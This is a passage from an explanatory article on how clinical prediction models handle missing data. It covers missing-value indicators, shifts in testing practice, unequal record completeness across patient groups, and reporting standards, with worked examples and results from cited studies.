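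Multiple imputation scored much higher here, at 0.663, but the comparison is unfair because Groenwold used the outcome to fill the new patients' gaps, as he had for the training patients, and no hospital knows the outcome in advance. By a rough calculation, drawing the missing values without using the outcome would have given about 0.58, which is still better than 0.541, but by much less. Groenwold warns against treating results from one artificial dataset as advice on methods.

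### A hospital that starts testing everyone

The earlier lactate example shows which patients the errors affect. The model with an indicator gave the 600 untested patients a 5% risk of death. It gave tested patients a 10% risk at a lactate of 2 and a 30% risk at a lactate of 4. The hospital now starts testing everyone on arrival, and the next 1,000 patients are just like the last 1,000. The 600 whom doctors would have left untested all have a lactate of 2. Their indicator is now 0 instead of 1, so the model gives each of them a 10% risk and predicts 60 deaths among them, but only 30 occur.

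The model's prediction of a 10% risk of death was correct for training patients with a lactate of 2. Doctors were also worried about those patients, and the 10% reflected both the lactate value and the doctors' concern. Under the new rule, 800 patients have a lactate of 2 and 50 of them die, so the correct prediction is 6.25%.

Other codings have the same problem. The table shows the deaths that three models trained on the old data would predict under the new rule.

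| Patients under the new rule | Actual deaths | Zeros and indicator | Zeros alone | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 whom doctors would not have tested, lactate 2 | 30 | 60 | 94 | 31 |
| 200 whom doctors would have tested, lactate 2 | 20 | 20 | 31 | 10 |
| 200 whom doctors would have tested, lactate 4 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 35 |

Coding missing values as zero without an indicator performs worst, because the fitted line was already too high at a lactate of 2. Multiple imputation (here using the outcome in training) predicts the risk of formerly untested patients almost exactly, but only by luck. It assumes that they resemble tested patients with the same outcome, so it gives 45% of them a lactate of 4. Most of these patients with imputed values survive, which lowers the predicted risk at a lactate of 4 from 30% to 17.5%, far below the true risk for the sickest patients.

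### When only the record-keeping changes

The reasons for missing data can also change without any change in medical practice. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a regional American health provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for the virus. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them presumably at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report it to the hospitals. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift, a change in the pattern of missing data while the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

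Their form is hypothetical, but the gradual switch to a new American birth certificate was a real change of this kind. Chen and colleagues predicted its effect on their model but did not measure it.

The main result of Zhou and colleagues depends on whether the data show which values are missing. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 adults are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of severe illness, while the other 200 have a 10% risk. Vaccination status is missing for a random half of the adults. If missing values are coded as 0, the same as unvaccinated, then 400 people have a 1 and 600 have a 0, and the model learns a risk of 4.7% for people with a 0. Once the new form records everyone's status, only the 200 unvaccinated people have a 0, but the model still predicts a 4.7% risk for them, less than half their true risk of 10%.

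If the analyst marks the blanks as unknown, the model learns 2% for vaccinated, 10% for unvaccinated and 3.6% for unknown. All three figures remain correct after the form changes, when the unknown group no longer has any patients.

Zhou and colleagues proved in general that the best prediction from the values and the indicators stays the same after the change if values go missing by chance or for reasons that depend only on variables that are always recorded. Under these conditions, however, missingness carries no information about the outcome beyond what the recorded data contain. The proof applies to an indicator that separates "unknown" from "no", but not to one for a missing lactate, which reflects a doctor's judgement and is the kind of indicator that the first premise makes attractive.

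Without missing-data indicators, there is no upper limit on how much a change in which values are missing can harm a model's performance. In one example, two columns hold the same measurement. In the training data, the first column is nearly always zero-filled and the second is nearly always complete, so a linear model relies on the second. At the new site the pattern is reversed, and the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone. Renaming a laboratory test can cause this reversal.

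In another example, the model does worse than guessing the average outcome. Let Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise and X₂ = −3X₁ + noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The effects of X₁ on Y cancel, so guessing the average of Y gives a mean squared error of 2. If zeros replace X₁ after training, the model's predictions still include the −3X₁ in X₂ but no longer the 3X₁ that offset it, and its mean squared error is 10.

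Zhou and colleagues also offer a correction for missing values that are recorded as zeros and not marked as missing. An analyst can't tell from the zeros alone how many true values are missing, but can estimate how completely one site records them relative to another. If 80% of patients have a vaccination on record at one site and 40% at another, and the true rates are equal, the second site records half as large a share of its vaccinations. The analyst can then delete half of the first site's vaccination entries at random and retrain the model for the second site.

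The correction did not help on real intensive-care records from two hospitals. A linear model trained at one hospital predicted death within 48 hours at the other with an AUROC of 0.593, and the two corrected versions did worse, at 0.540 and 0.555. A model trained on the second hospital's own patients reached 0.713. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as in which data were missing, and doctors probably did not order tests at random. Both would violate the method's assumptions.

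### Matching the method from training to use

A hospital cannot always control why values are missing, but it can choose how to handle them. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) asked which methods work together when a model is developed, validated (tested on new patients) and used. They simulated 600 scenarios 100 times each, with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. One of two predictors was missing in 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, and the reason it was missing could differ between development and validation.

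If a hospital requires complete data before it calculates a risk, the best way to develop the model depends on why values were missing from the training data.

| What the gaps in the training data depended on | Methods that lost little accuracy on complete new patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the other predictor | Complete patients only; pattern submodels; multiple imputation with the outcome |
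| The missing value and the other predictor | Complete patients only; pattern submodels |
| The outcome and the other predictor | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| All three | None |

Doctors' unrecorded worries link missingness to the outcome and may well depend on the missing value too, so hospital data can easily belong in the last row. Tsvetanova and colleagues nevertheless recommend multiple imputation that includes the outcome when new patients will have complete data. This is a reasonable default, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

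Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend that, if a hospital will use a model on patients with missing data, the same method should handle the gaps at every stage of the model's development and use. When the hospital filled gaps with the average, models developed with any other method lost calibration. QRISK, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, has this mismatch. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator fills a new patient's gaps with average or most common values. Ideally, Tsvetanova and colleagues would have one model for patients with complete data and another for the rest.

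They also examined 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 died within 90 days. They developed models on 100 resampled versions of the data and tested each on the original. For models meant to be used with multiple or regression imputation at the bedside, validating with either method gave similar results, but validating by filling in averages, including only patients with complete data, or using pattern submodels gave quite different results. This was a mild test, because the registry had already removed every variable missing more than 20% of its values.

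A team should first decide how the hospital will handle a new patient's missing data, then choose methods for developing and validating the model to match. A team validating someone else's model should use the method planned for the clinic, even if the developers used another. This advice is partly true by definition, because Tsvetanova and colleagues measured a validation's bias as the difference between its result and the result with the clinic's method. Using the same method also does not ensure that data are missing for the same reasons. In the lactate example, the hospital used the same constant and the same indicator throughout, but its predictions for 600 patients still doubled.

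### Models that change who gets tested

So far the changes in testing have come from outside the model, but Groenwold's main worry is that the model itself may cause them. Suppose a printed score chart gives the fewest points to patients with no cholesterol result. A general practitioner who reads the chart learns that ordering the test is informative, and she may begin to order it for patients she would not have tested before. More healthy patients then have a result, so having one is no longer a sign of concern, but the chart still scores it as one. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will give less weight to missingness, and doctors who notice may change their testing habits again.

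Groenwold expects less of this when the model runs inside the record system and flags high-risk patients, because doctors may not know which inputs it uses. But doctors can see the inputs if the software lists the reasons for a prediction, and an alarm can lead to tests even if nobody knows how the model works. Before the universal testing rule, a relative's request for a lactate test could raise a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 10%, with a result of 2 and no change in her health. If the hospital repeats blood tests for everyone at 10% or more, she would then be tested again because of the first test.

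The loop is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. Groenwold set the new testing patterns in his simulation directly and did not model doctors reacting to a score.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Even if testing might change, a hospital could still choose the method with the best expected accuracy. The case for using missingness holds up surprisingly well by that criterion. In Groenwold's simulation, replacing missing values with zeros and adding a missingness indicator gave a Brier score of 0.197 when the reasons for missing data stayed the same, compared with 0.216 for multiple imputation (lower is better). When everyone was measured, the scores were 0.220 and 0.211. The indicator's gain of 0.019 in the first case is about twice its loss of 0.009 in the second, so it has the better expected score unless the chance of universal testing is above roughly two in three.

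But hospitals act on thresholds, and the number of patients above a threshold can change greatly while an average barely moves. Suppose a senior doctor sees every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. In the lactate example, she sees 400 of the 1,000 patients before the testing rule and all 1,000 after it. Yet the Brier score rises only from 0.0885 to 0.0900, and the AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.69. A committee that looked at these two scores would have little reason to suspect that the model no longer helped her choose which patients to see.

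Average accuracy is a better guide when nobody acts on individual predictions, such as when a manager estimates how many staff are needed tonight. The predicted total still matters, though, and after the rule the model predicts 140 deaths when 110 occur.

### Monitoring and updating

Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020) warn in an editorial, *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, that a prediction model containing a missing indicator works as intended only while values keep going missing for the same reasons. One reply is that every clinical model depends on conditions that change. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), including van Smeden, point out that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and over time, so a model's performance will too. If a hospital has to monitor and update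 its models anyway, it can also watch for changes in missing data with little extra work.

For the lactate model this works well. A simple count shows the share of missing results dropping from 60% to zero on the day the rule takes effect. Detecting the error from deaths would take much longer. After 250 patients the model predicts 35 deaths and about 27 or 28 occur, a difference that could easily be chance. After 1,000 patients, the gap between 140 predicted and 110 observed is hard to dismiss. The model is also simple to repair. Lowering every predicted risk by three percentage points restores the correct total and gives risks of 7% at a lactate of 2 and 27% at a lactate of 4. Re-estimating the whole formula on the new patients gives the correct risks of 6.25% and 30%.

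The same checks could miss the problem in Groenwold's simulation when a random half of patients are missing the value. The share of missing values stays at about 50%, and the average prediction is off by only 2.4 points. The error becomes obvious only if somebody checks calibration separately for patients with and without the value, because the predictions are too high in one group and too low in the other. Any hospital that uses missingness in a model should probably run this check routinely.

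If staff treat patients differently because of high predicted risks and save some of them, the model will appear to overestimate risk even though its predictions were right for patients who got the old care. Monitoring also depends on outcomes arriving soon enough to be useful. A hospital learns within days or weeks whether its patients died, but the developers of a ten-year cardiovascular score would wait a decade for complete outcomes. Until then, they have to rely on counts of missing values and on the practices that use the score telling them about new testing policies.

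## Patients whose records are thinner

The reasons for missing data also differ between patients at the same hospital. A patient who has been with one practice for twenty years may have a nearly complete record. Patients who joined last month, move between health systems or put off visits they can't afford have more blanks, and those blanks are weaker evidence about their health. A coding rule can therefore work well for long-standing patients and badly for these other patients.

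Even in intensive care, staff do not measure everyone equally often. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) studied 23,426 patients in Boston and adjusted for how ill they were. In the first 24 hours, staff recorded blood pressure an average of 34.2 times for white patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients. A difference of one or two readings a day hardly affects most models. Age made a larger difference, as staff recorded temperature 9.7 times for patients aged 18 to 30 and 12.2 times for those over 65. Unequal access to care outside the hospital probably produces much wider gaps.

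### Equal risk, unequal testing

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 1,000 patients each. In each group, 60 of the 200 patients with high blood sugar will have a heart attack, as will 40 of the other 800. The groups therefore have the same risk, but doctors have tested the blood sugar of 90% of group A and only 40% of group B, choosing patients at random within each group.

A model estimates risk from blood sugar alone, and a medical practice treats everyone with a predicted risk of 8% or more. If the analyst codes a missing result as 0, the same as normal, the model gives a 30% risk to patients with a high result and 7% to everyone else. If the analyst codes it as "unknown", the model gives 30% for a high result, 5% for a normal one and 10% for no result.

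| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High result on record | 180 | 80 |
| Normal result on record | 720 | 320 |
| No result | 100 | 600 |
| Actual heart attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Zero-filling: predicted heart attacks | 111 | 89 |
| Zero-filling: patients treated | 180 | 80 |
| Zero-filling: heart attacks missed | 46 | 76 |
| "Unknown": predicted heart attacks | 100 | 100 |
| "Unknown": patients treated | 280 | 680 |
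| "Unknown": heart attacks missed | 36 | 16 |

Zero-filling makes group B look healthier than it is, and the practice misses 30 more heart attacks in group B than in group A. The unknown category corrects the predicted totals, but the practice then misses more heart attacks in group A and treats more than twice as many people in group B, although the two groups are equally healthy. If the practice treated only patients with a risk of 15% or more, using the unknown category would lead it to miss 46 heart attacks in group A and 76 in group B, the same as with zero-filling. Neither coding can identify which of group B's 600 untested patients have high blood sugar. Testing everyone would leave 40 missed heart attacks in each group.

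In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) proved that, in a linear model with equally healthy groups, such false zeros shrink the coefficient of the affected predictor and shift weight to complete predictors correlated with it. If all the effects and correlations are positive, fewer people from the group with more false zeros then score above a high cut-off. The reverse can happen when predictors are negatively correlated. For example, visits to a paediatrician and visits to an internist can both signal poor health, but few people make both kinds. In the team's experiments, the group with more false zeros usually had the lower selection rate.

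Akpinar and colleagues used an American county's birth records to predict whether child protective services would remove a child from the family within three years. The county had more data on the mental health care of mothers on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than on that of privately insured mothers. The researchers widened this gap by setting the mental and behavioural health fields to 0 for everyone not on Medicaid. The model then selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The programme that the experiment imitated offers selected families voluntary help, so thinner records would make privately insured families less likely to be offered it. Thinner records would instead protect these families if selection led to an investigation.

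Leaving the fields out reversed the difference between Medicaid and other families rather than removing it, and it led the model to select more Black families when it selected fewer than about 7% of all families. Multiple imputation also failed in a test on criminal records, because it had to treat every 0 as missing, including the many true zeros.

Akpinar and colleagues propose replacing each 0 with the average true value of all the zeros in that person's group. In the two-group example, 20 of group A's 820 zeros and 120 of group B's 920 belong to patients with high blood sugar. A model with the correct coefficients would then give patients with a 0 a risk of 5.6% in group A and 8.3% in group B. Both figures are right on average, but the practice would then treat all 1,000 patients in group B. More predictors would spread out patients' risks and make the result less extreme. In the criminal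 records, this replacement and a matching correction to the training reduced the differences in selection with almost no loss of accuracy. The method requires an estimate of how many zeros are false in each group, and the team has not yet tried it on the birth data.

### Filling methods that score alike

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the method used to fill in missing data changes how well a model works for different groups. It describes three ways in which records become unequal.

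| Scenario | What determines whether a value is present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to good care | The patient's group | Insurance does not cover an annual check-up |
| Misinformed collection | Another recorded value, under guidelines based on a different group | Women with heart failure more often have fatigue, but chest pain is what prompts a test |
| Confirmation bias | The value itself, or an unrecorded sign of it | Doctors record a weight when a patient looks underweight or overweight |

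The team simulated each scenario 100 times with 10,100 patients, about 100 of them from a minority group whose disease had a different pattern in the two predictors. They deleted values of one predictor and filled the gaps in four ways: with the median, with multiple imputation, with multiple imputation that also used group membership, and with that last method plus missing indicators. They then used logistic regression to predict who had the disease.

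When limited access caused the gaps, all four methods had similar AUROCs across the whole population. Within the minority, however, the AUROC was about 0.1 higher when multiple imputation used group membership than when it did not. Under misinformed collection, using group membership made the minority's predictions worse, and under confirmation bias it made no clear difference. Because only one patient in a hundred belonged to the minority, these effects barely change the overall AUROC.

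It may seem odd that information about a group can harm that group. In a longer version of the paper from 2023, Jeanselme and colleagues explain this for the simplest method, filling with an average. The mean squared error of the filled values is

(fill − average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Suppose recorded blood sugar averages 110 mg/dL over all patients and 120 in one group, whose doctors test only people with symptoms. If that group's untested patients actually average 108, estimating their blood sugar with the overall average is off by 2, and using the group's own average is off by 12. If they actually average 118, the errors are 8 and 2. The recorded data are identical in both cases, so a modeler cannot tell from them which average to use.

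The team also used real patient data from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. They used 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict whether each of 36,296 adults would die in the following seven days. Doctors had placed fewer orders for Black patients (5.2 on average, against 5.9 for others), for women and for publicly insured patients. But Black patients, like others, had received about 41 of the 67 tests, so their records were probably less up to date rather than emptier.

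| Method | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.748 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.742 |
| Multiple imputation using ethnicity, sex or insurance | 0.738 |
| The same, plus missing indicators | 0.786 |

The team then supposed that the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted the deaths among those left out. The first three methods had nearly the same AUROCs, but compared with plain multiple imputation, the version that used ethnicity gave priority to half as many Black patients and doubled the gap in missed deaths, to their disadvantage. It also produced the largest gap by insurance but the smallest by sex. The longer version of the study included even simpler methods. The model missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among others when the team filled in missing values with each ethnic group's own average (AUROC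 0.744), but a smaller share when they used the overall average (AUROC 0.745).

These gaps are less certain than the AUROCs because a few patients could change them. The test set had about 3,600 patients. If 6.5% were Black, as in Shi and colleagues' sample from the same database, that is about 235 people, and only those who died count towards missed deaths. Jeanselme and colleagues do not expect the same pattern elsewhere, and conclude only that no method was best for every group. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews earlier experiments suggesting that unfairness from imputation tends to grow with the share of missing values and with the imbalance in group sizes.

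*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) tested the effect of unequal gaps in records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to that database. The researchers removed whole kinds of data, such as laboratory results or clinical notes, at rates that depended on patients' age and severity of illness. Two existing models designed for incomplete records, GRAPE and MUSE, generally performed worse in the groups with the most missing data. Predictions may be less accurate for older and sicker patients even when their records are complete, so the missing data may not explain the whole drop.

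A model can also score better on a group with thinner records. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a Michigan model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Answers to a stress questionnaire were missing for 22% of Black patients and 15% of white patients, and other survey items showed similar differences. But the model's AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients.

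Black patients had more varied levels of risk, which makes ranking easier. When the team matched each Black patient with the most similar white patient, the AUROC for white patients rose to 0.88. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but matching had closed less than half of the gap and discarded most of the white patients. The study did not compare ways of filling in the missing answers, so it cannot show how much harm the missing answers did to Black patients. It does show that a high AUROC for a group is poor evidence that the group's missing data did no harm.

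### Indicators as a correction and as a stand-in

Indicators gave the best overall AUROC in the Boston data. In the Leuven catheter study, Gao and colleagues reported that indicators also generally gave the best calibration and ran fastest. These results don't show whether indicators are fair to patients with thin records.

In the two-group example, the unknown category serves as an indicator. It corrected the predicted number of heart attacks in group B from 89 to 100 without using anyone's group membership. The Boston data also provide some support for indicators, since imputation with them gave the smallest difference in AUROC between Black patients and others.

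The same method gave the largest difference in AUROC between publicly and privately insured patients. In the simulation of limited access, where only minority patients had missing values, adding indicators made predictions for the minority worse. An indicator could equal 1 only for a minority patient, so it partly revealed group membership. In the two-group example, 600 of the 700 patients with no result belong to group B. A developer who deliberately leaves group membership out of the model restores much of that information by adding the indicator.

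This matters most when values are missing for different reasons in the two groups. Suppose group A has 9,000 patients, and its doctors skip the test for 900 whom they rightly consider healthy. Of those 900, 2% will have a heart attack. Group B still has 600 untested patients with a 10% risk. The model learns one risk for all 1,500 untested patients, which is (18 + 60) / 1,500, or 5.2%. That is about half the true risk for the untested patients in group B, so the practice would treat none of them.

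Removing the indicator may not solve this, since other codes can also show that a value is missing. Letting the indicator have a different effect in each group would give the correct 2% and 10%, but the model would then need each patient's group as an input, which some hospitals will not accept. It seems reasonable to keep an indicator if untested patients have similar risks in every group, and to distrust it if they don't. Checking this requires knowing patients' groups during the audit, but the model itself doesn't have to use them.

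### When race or ethnicity is unknown

Group membership is also often missing. In Shi and colleagues' Boston sample, ethnicity was missing for 14.7% of patients and for 19.2% of those who died. An auditor who dropped these patients would lose nearly a fifth of the deaths, which are the only cases used to calculate a missed-death rate.

Suppose A and B are ethnic groups and staff record ethnicity only when they take blood. The 700 untested patients in the original example then have no ethnicity on record. The model fills in their missing results with zeros and misses all 70 of their heart attacks. The auditor's findings depend on how she handles these patients in her analysis.

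| Treatment of unknown ethnicity | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed in "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ethnicity, if she had it | 46% | 76% | – |
| Drop the patients | 40% | 40% | – |
| Keep them as a group | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Count each as half A and half B | 57% | 68% | – |

Dropping the patients hides the gap completely. Keeping them as a group shows that something is badly wrong, but not that most of the people affected belong to group B. The last row shows what she might get if she estimated ethnicity from addresses in a town where half the residents belong to each group. That estimate recovers 11 of the 30 percentage points.

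Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, used real records to measure the effect of dropping patients. They studied 5.3 million American primary care patients whose race or ethnicity eventually reached the database. For 73% it arrived late, and those patients were older and sicker and made more visits. The team calculated health measures for early 2018 twice, first with the race data available at the time, which covered 59% of patients, and then with race known for everyone.

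The early figures were too low by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The figure for the share of Hispanic patients who had an HbA1c test was off by 5.56 points. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an analyst compares two groups, but not always. In Arkansas, the early data showed practically no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a difference of more than five points. In individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. The study compared health and care, but an audit of a prediction model has the same weakness if it drops the same patients. The study also excluded the roughly 11% of patients whose race data never arrived, so its results don't cover them.

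Gosciak and colleagues then estimated the missing entries from first names, surnames and addresses. The AUROC of these estimates was 0.94 for Hispanic patients but 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The estimates brought each group's figures closer to the truth on average, but they significantly improved comparisons between groups for only three of the six health measures. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved more generally that many common measures of disparity cannot be determined as a single value, even with census data linking names and places to race. In the example, group B's missed rate would be 26 points lower than group A's if all 70 missed heart attacks among the unknown patients belonged to group A, and 38 points higher if all 70 belonged to group B.

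Published audits handle missing demographic data differently. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) kept "unknown" as a category when adjusting for demographic differences, then repeated the analysis without those patients. The findings for sex, age and socioeconomic status still held, but those for race became less precise. *Validation of 4 Risk Stratification Tools for Delirium in the Emergency Department* combined patients of unknown or undisclosed race with every non-white group as "other", because the groups were small. A tool could therefore perform poorly for Black patients and still perform well on average for the "other" group. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, which compared four ways of estimating these entries for children in Atlanta, treats the estimates as substitutes for use in analysis, not as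 replacements for what families report.

Better recording would help more than any of these methods, and it may be achievable. Gosciak and colleagues found little sign that patients' reluctance to answer caused the delays in recording race. The delays varied greatly between record systems, and patients whose practices also used software for billing and administration were more likely to have their race recorded on time.

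## Checking whether the coding changed the result

Readers can't judge how missing data was coded if the developers don't describe it. In the Leuven study, Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models for predicting catheter infections. For 11 of them, the developers reported neither how much data was missing nor how they handled it. Of the other five teams, three dropped incomplete patients, one used multiple imputation and one used missing indicators. None of the developers discussed what a hospital should do when a new patient's record is missing data.

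Reporting is somewhat better for surgery. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 machine-learning studies published up to June 2023. Of these, 114 reported missing data. Twenty-two studies used only complete patients and 93 used imputation. Of the 93, 45 filled gaps with a simple statistic or category, 29 used multiple imputation, 12 used a machine-learning model and 10 used values from similar patients. (A few used more than one method.) The other 76 studies did not report missing data, but few of them are likely to have had complete hospital records.

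The group of 45 includes both studies that marked missing values with a "missing" category and studies that replaced them with the average, which tends to conceal that they were missing. Readers could rarely rerun the analysis to see how this choice affected the results, because 180 of the 190 studies used private data.

Two recent standards for prediction models include several items on missing data. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report about a model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging how well a team developed and tested one.

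| Standard | Entry | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 7 | Data preparation and quality checks, and whether they were similar across social groups |
| TRIPOD+AI | 11 | How the authors handled missing data, and why they omitted any |
| TRIPOD+AI | 20b | How much data was missing |
| TRIPOD+AI | 26 | How missing data may limit or bias the results |
| TRIPOD+AI | 27a | What to do about an unavailable value when the model is in use |
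| PROBAST+AI | 2.2 | Whether preprocessing was similar for all patients |
| PROBAST+AI | 2.4 | Whether each predictor is available when the model needs it |
| PROBAST+AI | 4.3 | Whether the analysis handled patients with missing data appropriately |

Authors who followed item 27a would fill the gap that all 16 catheter teams left. But a team that codes every blank as 0 can satisfy item 11 by saying so, because Collins and colleagues set rules for reporting and leave the choice of method to the researchers. Item 20b also depends on authors knowing what is missing. A table of missing values would have shown the Barcelona heart-failure data as 100% complete, even though most weights were recorded as zero. Question 4.3 of PROBAST+AI requires a judgement, but an assessor can rarely tell from the published paper alone whether another coding would have changed the predictions.

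TRIPOD+AI also has an item on whether the analysis code is available, and for missing data the code may be more useful than the methods section. A single command such as fillna(0) can replace the missing values in a hundred columns with zeros. When an AI coding agent writes the script, the researchers may not know that it made this choice. They can test the agent beforehand on a small table of easily misread values, such as a zero that means "no admissions", a zero that means "not weighed" and a −9 that means "refused", and check how its script handles each. They should also have the agent print the number of values it fills in each column, broken down by why they were missing where the record gives a reason.

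### Examining the gaps before fitting a model

The easiest check is a table comparing outcomes for patients with and without a recorded value for each variable. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (Çınar and Adalı, 2026) gives these figures for lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, in SEER, a group of American cancer registries. Çınar and Adalı trained models on 87,281 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2021 to predict at diagnosis whether a patient would die within 12 months, and tested them on 22,012 patients diagnosed in 2022.

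| Variable | Share missing | Deaths when missing | Deaths when recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 15.4% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Invasion of the pleura, the lining of the lung | 67.1% | 47.0% | 11.5% |
| Time from diagnosis to treatment | about 18% | 73.0% | 26.8% |

All three gaps are clearly informative, but the table doesn't show why. Çınar and Adalı suggest that some patients were too unwell for a full set of examinations, which is plausible for tumour size. The gap in pleural invasion may have a different explanation. Pathologists mostly assess it in tissue removed by a surgeon, and the share of patients with an entry (33%) is close to the share who had surgery in those years (29%). People fit for surgery tend to live longer. An entry for pleural invasion may therefore indicate surgery that took place after the model is supposed to make its prediction.

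The researchers did spot this problem with treatment time. A blank there usually means that the patient never received treatment, which nobody can know on the day of diagnosis. They therefore excluded it from the main model, along with four other treatment variables. One of these, the reason for not operating, included a category for patients who died before their operation, and all 116 of them died within the year. Including the five variables would have raised the best model's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.880. A table of outcomes by code takes minutes to make and shows categories like this one.

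The table does not show how much information a gap adds to the other predictors. For example, patients with no recorded tumour size probably tend to have advanced cancer, but the model already includes their cancer stage. The test that Chen and colleagues ran on the birth-certificate data partly addresses this, because its model also includes the other predictors. The usual alternative, Little's test, compares the averages of recorded variables between patients with different patterns of gaps. To compare the two tests, Chen and colleagues removed ages from intensive-care records by chance in 200 datasets and according to the patients' other data in another 200.

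| Share of ages removed | Random gaps wrongly rejected: Little | Random gaps wrongly rejected: Chen | Non-random gaps detected: Little | Non-random gaps detected: Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

Little's test was the better detector here. It caught every non-random dataset, and its false-alarm rate stayed near the roughly 5% that is normal at the threshold both tests used. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their test raised fewer false alarms when 20% or 30% of the ages were missing. Their test does have a different advantage in that an analyst can see on the model's curve whether patients with a missing value have a higher or lower risk, and by how much.

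A more informative check is to train a model to predict the missing indicator M. Chen and colleagues did this for nine incomplete predictors in intensive-care data, and seven of the models had an AUROC above 0.84. The curves also suggested why values were missing. When bilirubin was missing, the odds that sodium was missing too were about 3.8 times those for patients with a recorded bilirubin, whatever its value. This pattern reflects laboratory routine, because tests are run in panels. The larger panel includes both substances and the basic one includes only sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result always has a sodium result as well. Urea was more often missing when the patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that a doctor had judged a blood test unnecessary.

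These models can't show whether a missing value itself affected its chance of being missing. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues removed 30% of ages, using a rule that either ignored age or included it. Their model predicted which ages were missing with 90.8% accuracy when the rule ignored age and 91.6% when it included age. An analyst couldn't tell from either figure alone which rule had been used.

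### Refitting the model under other codings

The analyst can then fit the model under two or three codings and compare the predictions. The comparison has to include predictions for individual patients. In the lactate example, with 600 untested patients, 200 with a lactate of 2 and 200 with a lactate of 4, adding a missing-value indicator to zero-filling changed neither the AUROC nor the average prediction. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk of 12% or more would treat 400 patients under zero-filling alone and 200 with the indicator.

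A useful comparison keeps each patient's predictions under both codings and counts how many cross the treatment threshold in each direction, separately for patients with and without missing data. It should also change only the coding, and the SEER study is a good example. In their main analysis, Çınar and Adalı filled missing numbers with the median and missing categories with the most common one. In a second analysis, planned in advance, they added an indicator for each incomplete number and a "missing" level for each incomplete category, which raised the number of columns from 91 to 104. They kept the same settings, data split, rule for choosing a threshold and random seed.

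All four model types improved slightly on the 2022 patients, with AUROC gains of 0.0036 to 0.0048. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, went from 0.840 to 0.843, and logistic regression went from 0.835 to 0.840. The Brier score also improved, by 0.0015 to 0.0020, while calibration hardly changed.

These gains are small, given that missing values separated patients with a 62% risk of death from patients with a 30.5% risk, probably because stage and metastases had already identified most of the same patients. They are still about as large as the gain from a more complicated algorithm, since logistic regression with the indicators matched gradient boosting without them. Spending weeks choosing between algorithms while accepting the default fill would therefore have been a poor use of a team's time.

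Çınar and Adalı conclude that the new coding would modestly improve the model if values keep going missing for the same reasons. Their test could hardly have contradicted this, because the 2022 patients came from the same registries, whose staff followed the same manuals. Good overall calibration also doesn't show that the main model estimated risk correctly for patients with missing values. If it underestimated risk by five percentage points for the 15.4% with no tumour size and overestimated it by 0.9 points for everyone else, the average predicted risk would still be about right.

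Another coding choice in the study mattered more than the indicators. To see what the model added to current practice, the researchers compared it with a simple rule that flags every patient with stage IV cancer. In the 2022 group, 743 patients had an unknown stage, and the rule treated them as low-risk. But 325 of them (43.7%) died within the year, a rate above the model's threshold of 34.1%. The published counts are enough to calculate what happens if the rule flags these patients too.

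| Method | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage IV only | 9,692 | 5,676 | 1,850 |
| Stage IV or unknown | 10,435 | 6,001 | 1,525 |
| Gradient boosting | 10,309 | 6,143 | 1,383 |

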